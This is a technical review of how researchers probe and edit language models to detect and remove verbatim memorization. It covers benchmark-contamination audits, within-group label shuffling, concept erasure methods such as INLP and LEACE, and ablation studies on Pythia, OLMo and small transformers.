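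The problem was the baseline, which depends on how the reference items are split. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null, the shuffled results. The original test ignored this variation. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the true spread is √(1 + 1.30²) to √(1 + 1.56²), or 1.64 to 1.85, times the spread the test assumed. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 16% to 19%.

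Braun fixes this by adding random noise to each shuffled result, using the correction's measured standard deviation. This raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so none of the audits found contamination. The problem hadn't appeared in the simulations because the surface feature used to form the placebo groups closely tracked the real difference between the texts. On real text, researchers don't know which feature to use, and a poor choice makes the split nearly arbitrary.

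### What the null result means

The probe detected nothing, although the model had clearly retained something about the questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had found AUCs close to 0.5 for questions that appeared once or twice, and Braun's audits extend this negative result to 7 and 50 copies. These results don't show that language models lack a familiarity signal, or that such a signal requires more than 50 copies.

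The signal may have been too weak for the test to detect. In simulations with 200 suspect items, the method reached 80% power when the planted signal raised accuracy by roughly one to two percentage points between the embedding and the best layer. In one simulation, choosing a poor surface feature lowered the power from 0.825 to 0.450. These figures also leave out the added noise, which makes the null 1.64 to 1.85 times as wide and so requires an effect larger by about the same factor at a given sample size. The PIQA audits had more items, which makes a weak signal easier to detect, but Braun cannot convert an effect size into a number of copies.

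The order test and the probe also measure different things. Oren and colleagues gave the model a sequence of questions, so it could use earlier questions to predict later ones, while Braun applied the probe to each question separately. A model might have learned which question follows another without representing either one as familiar on its own. A linear probe could also miss a signal that is nonlinear, appears at another token, or is strongest in the middle layers.

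Braun plans to measure how the signal grows by training small Pythia models on 0 to 32 copies of benchmark questions, and expects a curve of the form

signal = γ(1 − e^(−βm))

where m is the number of copies, γ is the maximum signal and β sets how quickly the signal approaches it. The Hubble models, with their randomly inserted test questions, could provide much of this evidence without new training.

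Detection is even harder when only part of the benchmark has leaked. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) considers an audit in which the model has seen only a share α of the benchmark. For a fixed probe, the advantage over guessing is proportional to α, so a two-point advantage falls to one point if half of the questions leaked. The paper also counts all measurements of one question as a single outcome, because treating them as independent would overstate the sample size.

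A clear positive result would establish contamination, but it would not distinguish recall from certainty, because Braun's baseline measures how predictable the text is for another model, not how certain the tested model is.

### Shuffling labels within groups

A simpler check works with almost any probe and needs no separate text classifier. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a language model to find inputs that make a short program produce a given output. The model sometimes derived the input from the program's structure and sometimes guessed whole strings and checked them. Pang and Wang trained a linear probe to predict the strategy from activations recorded before and during the model's written reasoning.

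Some programs lead to guessing more often than others, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the program. Shuffling all the labels would hide this because it also breaks the link between programs and strategies. Pang and Wang instead shuffled labels only among problems with the same program and test set. This keeps each group's proportion of guessing but breaks the link between the labels and the individual problems.

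| Where the labels were shuffled | Balanced accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Across all problems | 50% |
| Within each test set | 65% |
| Within each combination of program and test set | 76% |

A probe can therefore reach 76% without any information about the model's strategy on a particular problem. For a version of the model trained only on programs where several inputs give the same output, the probe beat this stricter null before the model had written any reasoning (p < 0.001). For a version also trained on programs with a single correct input, the probe beat it only after the model had analyzed the program. Against a null of 50%, this second probe would probably have looked successful from the start.

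The same check would suit many memorization probes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of licences and blog posts, and 90% of the licences but only 10% of the blog posts are memorized. A probe that only recognizes licences has a balanced accuracy of 90%. Shuffling all the labels gives a null of about 50%, while shuffling within each kind of text gives about 90%. The second null matches the probe's accuracy, which shows that the probe has found nothing specific to memorized passages.

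*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the formal basis for this test. If the labels are interchangeable within each group, every shuffle within the groups is as likely as the original arrangement, so the p-value is valid. The test doesn't control for differences within a group, such as between older and newer licences. A group is useful only if it contains both labels. In WikiMIA, the date of a text determines its label, so shuffling within each period changes nothing.

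Shuffling labels within smaller groups controls for more differences between texts but allows fewer shuffles. Laubrock shuffled labels among texts derived from the same source, which prevents a probe from benefiting from the topic. For memorization, each group could be a passage and its paraphrase. With seven pairs, there are only 2⁷, or 128, ways to assign the labels, compared with 3,432 without the pairing, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.008. According to *Multi-level block permutation*, some loss of power is unavoidable when shuffling is restricted, but the loss should be small in large datasets.

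Certainty is harder to handle because it varies continuously. A researcher can sort tokens into narrow ranges of certainty and shuffle within each range, but certainty still varies somewhat within a range. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids fixed groups by making some shuffles more likely than others, so that the shuffled data keep their relationship with the confounding variable. For a memorization probe, this would require estimating how the chance of a "memorized" label changes with certainty, and a poor estimate could bring the false positives back.

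## Removing rival signals and intervening on activations

Two other tests change the activations, which shuffled labels and text baselines leave as they are. A researcher can remove a rival signal, such as certainty, from the activations and retrain the memorization probe. A researcher can also change the activations while the model is running and see what happens to its predictions.

### Regressing out certainty

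Suppose one entry of an activation is

h = a·m + b·c + noise

Here m is memorization and c is certainty, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is ρ, and a and b measure how strongly each one affects h. To regress out certainty, a researcher fits a line that predicts h from c and subtracts the prediction. Memorized tokens tend to be certain, so the slope of the line is b + aρ rather than b, and the subtraction takes away some of the memorization signal too:

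h − (b + aρ)c = a(m − ρc) + noise

The variance of m − ρc is 1 − ρ², so the variance left from memorization is a²(1 − ρ²). This is 36% of a² when ρ is 0.8, about 10% when ρ is 0.95, and zero when ρ is 1.

If the activation contained only certainty, a would be zero and a new probe would find only noise, so a score above chance is evidence of some other signal. When ρ is high, a score at chance is harder to interpret, because the subtraction would also have removed most of any real memorization signal.

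A score above chance can mislead too, if the researcher measures certainty badly. Suppose the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the certainty that the model represents. Regressing it out leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the variance in certainty, and this remainder still tends to be higher on memorized tokens. A probe that detects only certainty could then pass the test. Using the wrong scale has a similar effect. When the probability of the top token rises only from 98% to 99.9%, its log-odds rise from 3.9 to 6.9. Regressing out several measures of certainty together would be safer.

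### Erasing a signal with a fixed projection

Regression needs the value of c for every token, including test tokens. Erasure methods instead learn one fixed change and apply it to any activation. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the unwanted signal, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the signal.

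INLP can remove a large part of the activation. In one test on the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of 768 dimensions to try to erase 18 part-of-speech labels, but a new probe could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. *LEACE* (2023), which reports this test, describes a method called least-squares concept erasure that removed only 17 dimensions. The method relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can't improve on a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label.

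For a yes-or-no signal, removing a single direction is therefore enough, as long as it makes the two averages equal. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that carries the difference between the averages, and reverses the rescaling. This changes the activations less than any other linear way to erase the signal. LEACE also works for a graded signal such as certainty, making every entry of the activation uncorrelated with the signal. A simpler method, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the difference between the averages without rescaling. One such projection erased gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

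The theorem helps explain why Rupa and Andy could still train new probes after removing a probe direction from Pythia-70M. A probe gives less weight to noisy entries, so its direction usually differs from the difference between the averages. Suppose memorized texts exceed controls by an average of 1 on each of two independent entries, and the second entry has twice the standard deviation of the first. The probe then gives the first entry about four times as much weight as the second. Removing the probe's direction leaves average differences of −0.18 and 0.71, which a new probe can use. Removing the difference between the averages would have guaranteed that no linear probe could separate those passages.

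Many steering experiments subtract a concept's direction while the model runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE for activations that have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions. In Pythia 1B, for instance, one entry of the residual stream is much larger than the others.

### Erasing certainty when it accompanies memorization

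He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that correlated signals cause the same problem for erasure as for regression. If the label and the rival signal are associated, erasing the rival from the whole dataset either prevents linear probes from detecting the label at all or still lets them detect the rival among examples with the same label.

Suppose certainty is high on 80 of 100 memorized tokens and 20 of 100 control tokens. A perfect memorization score, with 1 for memorized tokens and 0 for controls, averages 0.8 on high-certainty tokens and 0.2 on the rest. Erasing certainty forces these two averages to be equal. One way to do that is to subtract 0.6 from the score of every high-certainty token:

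| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Control | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Both columns now average 0.2. But the gap in the most common comparison, between a certain memorized token and an uncertain control, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. A probe can therefore lose accuracy after erasure even if it never used certainty. The new score still depends on certainty, since among memorized tokens it is lower for those the model predicts confidently.

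A study by He and colleagues examines medical images, where a hospital might want to share data that reveals a patient's diagnosis but not the treatment. In their chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the other images. After ordinary LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers propose a version that erases the treatment signal within each diagnosis. With this version, linear probes for the diagnosis regained most of the accuracy they had lost under ordinary LEACE.

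The same idea looks promising for memorization probes. A researcher would find the directions along which activations vary with certainty, first among memorized tokens and then among controls, and erase both sets of directions from all tokens. This should disable a probe that detects only certainty but largely preserve a memorization signal in a different direction, even when ρ is 0.8. The method assumes that certainty is encoded in the same directions within each group as between the groups. It also needs some confident controls and some uncertain memorized tokens, so it can't help when ρ is 1.

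### Three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions for each type from a separate dataset, so reasoning type and dataset were perfectly correlated: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

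Sahoo and colleagues then regressed out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. A new probe was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the source and the label are the same variable (ρ = 1). Regressing out the source gives the three groups practically the same average activation, and the theorem behind LEACE implies that linear probes then can't separate them. Accuracy would have fallen to about 33% even if Qwen3-14B represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the other two features.

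Format may still be the right explanation, because the datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and style. But researchers can't tell from this design whether the probe detects reasoning or the dataset. To find out, they would need a dataset with several types of reasoning in the same format. Regressing out a text's date in WikiMIA would remove the memorization signal in the same way, because the date determines the label.

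The study's other tests don't settle the matter. One compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. The paper treats this as close to the 33.3% expected by chance, but with several hundred answers the difference is too large to be luck. Another test predicted the type from the number of answer options alone. Only αNLI questions have two options, so this should allow 66.7% accuracy, but the paper reports 33.3%, which suggests an error.

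Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model by adding the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types. They tried this on at most 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, so

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

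This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect on reasoning. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one question, and even a direction that beat all 20 random ones would have had a p-value of 0.048. The more useful result is that random directions corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers. Hong and colleagues ran a similar test of their reasoning direction but did not compare it with random directions.

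### Predicting activations from several signals

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing. Their *encoding probe* uses ridge regression to predict the activations from several features at once. To measure what one feature contributes beyond all the others, they refit the probe without it and see how much the share of unexplained variance in the activations rises.

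If a, b and the noise variance are all 1 in the equation for h, and ρ is 0.8, the total variance is 4.6.

| Features in the encoding probe | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Memorization and certainty | 22% |
| Certainty only | 30% |
| Memorization only | 30% |
| Neither | 100% |

Leaving out memorization raises the unexplained variance by a²(1 − ρ²)/4.6, or about 8 percentage points. This is the same quantity that survives regression, expressed as a share of the total. Certainty alone also contributes 8 points. Together the two features explain 78% of the variance, so about 63 points could belong to either one, and neither method can divide those points between the two features.

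Shen and colleagues found that probes can easily detect a signal that makes up little of the activation. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and speech sounds with only 70.3%, yet the sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. After the researchers trained the model further to identify speakers, speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations in its top layers, but probes could still detect them.

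An encoding probe could therefore show whether a memorization probe with near-perfect accuracy reads a large or tiny part of the activation. But a feature made up of many numbers can explain more of the activation than a single yes-or-no label can, and ridge regression misses nonlinear effects. An encoding probe also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output, which can be large even when its contribution to the activation is small.

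### What a neuron writes

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Each MLP neuron has one fixed output vector, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

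Neurons look easier to interpret from their outputs than from the texts that activate them, which are often unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Neuron 1857 in Pythia 1B, which Slonski selected because it activates on memorized text, adds a multiple of the same vector whatever the passage. By itself, it therefore can't supply "nation" in one speech and "liberty" in another. At most, it could trigger later layers to retrieve the right word. Its output vector might show whether it does this or instead affects certainty. The neuron affects certainty if the vector mostly rescales the logits, as an entropy neuron's does, and helps with recall if later layers respond to the vector by retrieving particular words. A single probe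 direction shared by all memorized passages also can't contain a different next word for each of them.

### Information that is present but not used

A model can represent a property without using it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model became at its task. They used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

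| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The starting accuracy is high because BERT could see the words it was predicting in this version of the test. Erasing the part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT uses either that information or something closely tied to it. A probe detected phrase boundaries with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing them did no harm. We can conclude little about grammatical relations from the last row, because erasing them removed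 nearly the whole activation.

To check whether INLP had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations. They also report that probe accuracy was practically unrelated to a property's importance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.085. The correlation covers only six properties, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence.

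The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. In the LEACE paper's version of the experiment, which erased part of speech from one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, so some of its effect at layer 6 probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

### Suppressing each signal in turn

If erasing a memorization label makes a model stop reciting, the model may have lost its certainty instead. A crossed design can separate these possibilities. The researcher suppresses the probe directions for memorization, certainty and copying in turn, and measures three kinds of prediction each time:

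- Recall, on passages that the model has memorized.
- Copying, on the second appearance of unmemorized passages.
- Other confident predictions, such as well-known facts in new wording and counting sequences.

All three sets of text should start with similar probabilities for the correct token, because a probability that is already low has less room to fall. The researcher should also record whether the top prediction changes, because the model can become less certain without changing it.

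Certainty and copying serve as checks on the method. Suppressing certainty should lower the probabilities on all three sets, and suppressing copying should mainly affect the second set. If these predictions fail, the result for memorization will be hard to interpret. The next table gives the predicted effects of suppressing the memorization direction with an intervention whose strength increases with the probe's score.

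| What the memorization probe detects | Recall | Copying | Other confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal that only recall uses | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Certainty | Less confident | Less confident | Less confident |
| Certainty minus copying | Less confident | Unchanged | Less confident |
| Familiarity or style, not used for recall | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A recall signal with copies elsewhere in the model | Unchanged until every copy is gone | Unchanged | Unchanged |

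The formula in the third row is the one that could explain Slonski's results with repeated speeches. A copied passage scores zero on it, so the intervention does not affect copying. This row differs most clearly from the first in the last column, so it is important to measure other confident predictions.

Published experiments have tested parts of this design. Slonski suppressed memorization in Pythia 1B without raising the loss on ordinary text, but the model was not confident on most of that text to begin with. This result fits both the first and third rows of the table. Zhang, Shang and Li tested confident predictions on new material, using separate directions for detecting and steering. When they suppressed memorized math answers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy also fell on new problems that the model had solved before the intervention. This fits the second or third row better than the first,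 though general damage to the model could also explain it.

The closest experiment on certainty is Tighidet and colleagues' study of entropy neurons. Switching these neurons off in Phi-1.5 changed very few of the answers that came from the model's weights. This suggests that the model can retrieve facts without them, but they are only one of several influences on certainty. For copying, experiments have shown that small models need induction heads to continue made-up sequences, but continuing such sequences doesn't test recall. These studies used different models and methods, so together they don't form a complete crossed experiment. Running all nine combinations on one of the Hubble models would be much more informative, because its randomly inserted passages come with withheld passages for comparison.

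### Redundancy and side effects

When suppressing a direction has no effect, the model may be getting the same information from somewhere else. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT and trained new probes on the layers above. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, these probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, so the later layers had recovered most of the information. Models also seem to encode facts redundantly, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

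*Concept scrubbing*, which the LEACE paper introduced, addresses this by erasing a property from every layer. The researcher erases it from the first layer's input, runs that layer on the result, fits a new eraser to the output, and repeats the process for each later layer. The order matters because each erasure changes the activations in all later layers. Scrubbing a memorization label this way would show whether the model can still recite when no layer receives a linear version of the signal, though a nonlinear version could remain.

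Scrubbing can also make a model's predictions much worse. In the LEACE paper, removing part of speech from Pythia 6.9B raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.66. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the model relies on part of speech. But a predictor that uses only token frequencies, ignoring context, would have a loss of 2.66, and missing grammatical information can't explain why a model does worse than that. The scrubbing probably also produced activations that later layers handle badly. An older erasure method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 4.17.

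An intervention that stops recall may leave the information in the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Comparisons with random directions help separate a specific effect from general damage, but only after rescaling the random changes to the same size as the change under study. In a residual stream with 2,048 entries, a random direction carries on average 1/2,048 of the variance. A probe direction may carry far more, so whatever it represents, removing it can do more harm than removing a random one. Rupa and Andy compared their steering direction with a single random direction, but a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99.

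A stricter control than a random direction is one from a probe trained to separate two sets of unmemorized paraphrases, because it represents a real difference between texts. If suppressing it disrupts recall as much as suppressing the memorization direction does, the effect isn't specific to memorization. Another check is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods found that a dead salmon apparently responded to photographs of people.

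## Whether recall is a separate process in the model

A probe can isolate recall only to the extent that the model itself separates recall from other processes, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Some think the model has a mechanism that it uses for reciting and little else. Others think it recites with the same mechanisms it uses to predict any text, and that training on a passage many times only makes those predictions very confident. The term "memorization" may also cover several processes, such as reciting a speech and continuing a numbered list.

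### Editing a model to stop recitation

If recall has its own mechanism, researchers should be able to damage it without impairing the rest of the model. Slonski's intervention on Pythia 1B preserved the model's performance on ordinary text, but that text was mostly hard to predict. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of abilities after editing the weights of OLMo-2 7B.

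Their method relies on *loss curvature*, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in some direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is very high in a few directions, because a small change in those directions leaves the model unable to reproduce the passage. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a lot of text. The average curvature stays high in directions that many texts depend on. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the flattest directions to contain the weights used for recitation.

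To find them, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at its output, then found the main directions of each. This lets them write W as a sum of components:

W = sum over i and j of C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ

Here u_i is a gradient direction of strength λ_i, v_j is an activation direction of strength μ_j, and C_ij is the size of the component. The product λ_i μ_j estimates the component's curvature. The method keeps components in order, from the highest product down, until their products make up 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. If the products were 50, 10, 5 and 1, it would keep only the first component. Merullo and colleagues applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

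The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorized web passages, down from 99.9%. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, or about 0.18 nats per token. Other abilities suffered very unequally:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Computer science exam questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% |
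| TriviaQA, with a source text in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K math problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value.

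So the deleted components weren't specific to recitation. They may all be components that the model uses on few texts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and fact lookup also rely on narrowly used directions, and acknowledge that these directions could be used for precise calculation rather than for storing memories.

The drop to 3.4% also overstates how much the model forgot. The test requires 48 correct tokens in a row, and a model that gets each one right 93.2% of the time will pass only 3.4% of such tests. On a set of famous quotations, the model still passed 16.1% of the tests, but those tests cover only 8 tokens, so the same calculation gives a lower per-token accuracy of about 80%.

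It's also unclear how much the curvature matters. A simpler edit cut the smallest components of the matrices without measuring curvature. It left 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads instead. They searched for heads that Pythia-2.8B could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, and switched off 396 of its 1,024 heads. The model could then recite only 2,875 of 20,000 memorized passages, while its perplexity on the articles improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32. When they switched off 396 random heads, the model recited 4,326 passages, but its perplexity rose to 18.30. Recitation fell sharply in both cases, and choosing the heads carefully mainly protected ordinary prediction. This suggests that recitation is fragile and spread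 over many heads, rather than that the search found a memory mechanism.

Their confidence measurements better support a separate mechanism. The gap between the top two logits fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on others. However, the other passages were much harder to predict to begin with. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say they can't tell whether the loss of confidence is specific to memorized text, because they had no control text matched for predictability.

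The most precise intervention comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They estimated how much each parameter of Pythia 1B helped the model learn a passage during training on it, then set the most influential parameters to zero. Zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 stopped nearly all recitation and changed the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough.

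This is the best evidence for a mechanism that a researcher could isolate, but it has two gaps. Eichin and colleagues measured recitation on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the parameters, so the parameters might matter only for those passages. They also say the effects on other predictions are unclear. They trace a shared mechanism to a head in the first layer, and a head that early could easily do general work, such as recording the previous token. If so, removing it would also disrupt copying from the prompt.

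### What ordinary prediction contributes

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) gave an early argument that recall shares its mechanisms with ordinary prediction. They continued training Pythia models from a saved checkpoint, giving a "treatment" model new passages mixed into the usual data and a "control" model the usual data alone. The control predicted about 25% of the tokens that the treatment model recited, so predicting those tokens did not require having seen the passage.

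For the other 75%, Huang and colleagues tested whether the control's weights could do the same work. They gave both models the same prefix and copied activations from the treatment model into the control at one layer, which sometimes made the control produce the memorized token. They then compared copying the output of the treatment model's MLP with copying only the input, so that the control's own MLP had to process it:

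R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is the success rate with the MLP output copied, p_in is the rate with only the input copied, and p_none is the rate with neither. If the three rates were 60%, 44% and 20%, R would be 24/40, or 60%, meaning that the control's MLP, given the copied input, would achieve 60% of the gain that comes from copying the output. They used the same formula for attention.

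In models with 160 million parameters, R was above 50% in most layers. It was about 30% in a few early layers, which Huang and colleagues think probably store memorized information. The two models started from the same checkpoint and differed only in a short period of training, so most of their weights would be nearly identical even if recall used a small, fully separate mechanism. We'd therefore expect R to be high either way, which makes the low values in the early layers at least as informative as the high values elsewhere.

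In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced activations on the prefix with activations from random text. Some recited tokens didn't change, often ones that depended on grammar, such as a closing parenthesis after an opening one. They conclude that a model may store only some of the tokens in a passage and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction.

Better models also memorized longer stretches, and nearly all of them memorized normal passages better than passages with shuffled tokens. Both results suggest that general knowledge of language helps a model memorize. But the models also memorized parts of the shuffled passages, where knowledge of language helps very little, so they must have stored something about the particular sequence.

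### Models that memorize wrong answers

Recall is hard to separate from prediction in normal text because both usually give the same word. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made the two give different answers by training small transformers on a set of problems in which some of the given answers were wrong.

One task was adding two four-digit numbers. Of 40,000 training problems, 5% had a random answer with every digit wrong, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). The other task used made-up people and relationships. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. Again, 5% of the 6,400 training questions had random answers. A model can only produce these wrong answers by memorizing them.

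The addition model learned to add first. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled problems, although it had trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it had learned almost all of them and could still solve new problems.

Du and colleagues then used the *logit lens* to examine how the trained model processed the mislabeled problems. This method applies the model's output stage to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict from there. Just before the last layer, the top prediction was the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and the first digit of the memorized answer about 10% of the time. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model still computed the correct answer, then replaced it with the memorized one. On the relationship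 questions, a linear probe in a middle layer could identify the correct person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

The override acts mainly on the first digit. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the model almost always completed the sum correctly.

They also tested whether the memorized answers depend on the model's normal reasoning. For the question about Adam, they used INLP to erase linear information about the mentor from the residual stream. This made memorized answers substantially less likely, though it did more harm to correct answers on new questions. If the model had simply stored the question with its wrong answer, it wouldn't have needed to know who the mentor was. Switching off the attention heads needed for reasoning had similar effects. The model seems to combine many weak cues, including its own intermediate results, rather than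 look up the whole question.

The addition model stored memorized answers as small exceptions to existing patterns. One neuron was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564, and the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. When Du and colleagues restored the activations from before memorization in the later MLP layers, the model lost most of its memorized answers but could still add.

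Memorization here builds on ordinary computation, which doesn't fit the idea that recall is a fully separate mechanism. But memorization also adds something that researchers can remove, and ordinary prediction favored a different answer, which doesn't fit the idea that recall is only a more confident version of ordinary prediction.

The main doubt is whether this applies to verbatim text. The models were tiny and the answers contradicted a rule, whereas a memorized speech mostly agrees with what a model would predict anyway. Du and colleagues did find the same two stages in a 500-million-parameter model trained on the addition task. One could test this directly on text by applying the logit lens to memorized lines that contain a surprising word. If a more ordinary word ranks first in the middle layers and the memorized one replaces it later, recitation works in a similar way.

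### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Some of the disagreement could come from studying different kinds of memorized text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorts passages that pass the 32-token test into three types. A passage counts as *recited* if it has at least six copies in the training data. A passage with fewer copies is *reconstructed* if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, and *recollected* otherwise. The share of recollected passages grew from 4.49% in the smallest Pythia model to 11.34% in the largest.

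The researchers tested the division into three types by predicting which passages a model would memorize, using features such as the number of copies and the model's loss. A separate formula for each type did better overall than a single formula for all passages. Recollection was the exception, with many false alarms among the predictions.

Recollection is also the type that other researchers doubt most. Huang and colleagues read the rare passages that Pythia 6.9B had apparently memorized and found that 54% followed templates, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% contained patterns such as ordered numbers, and 8% combined frequent phrases. They found no convincing case of a model memorizing a passage from one exposure.

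Dentan and colleagues tested whether the three types correspond to differences inside the model. For each passage, they recorded how strongly every token attended to every earlier one, which gives a 64 × 64 grid for each layer. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify each passage from these grids as recited, reconstructed, recollected or not memorized. If the types use different attention mechanisms, the networks should be able to distinguish them.

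They compared 54 ways of dividing the passages into classes and scored each by the lowest F1 among its classes. F1 is high only if the network identifies most members of a class and rarely puts other passages in it. The last column of the table rescales F1 so that guessing scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%, because guessing correctly is easier with three classes than with four.

| Classes, besides "not memorized" | Lowest F1 | Rescaled |
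|---|---|---|
| Recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% | 53% |
| Up to 50 copies, code, other (best with four classes) | 72.8% | 64% |
| Reconstructed, other | 87.7% | 82% |
| Guessed, recalled (best overall) | 89.0% | 84% |

The networks correctly classified only 67% of recollected passages and misclassified another 18% as reconstructed. Dentan and colleagues therefore dropped recollection as a type. Their "guessed" class contains all the reconstructed passages, plus any whose continuation shares enough wording with its prefix. All other passages count as "recalled", regardless of how many copies are in the training data. For example, a list of similar file paths that appears five times moves from recollected to guessed. With the new classes, the networks classified about 90% of passages correctly.

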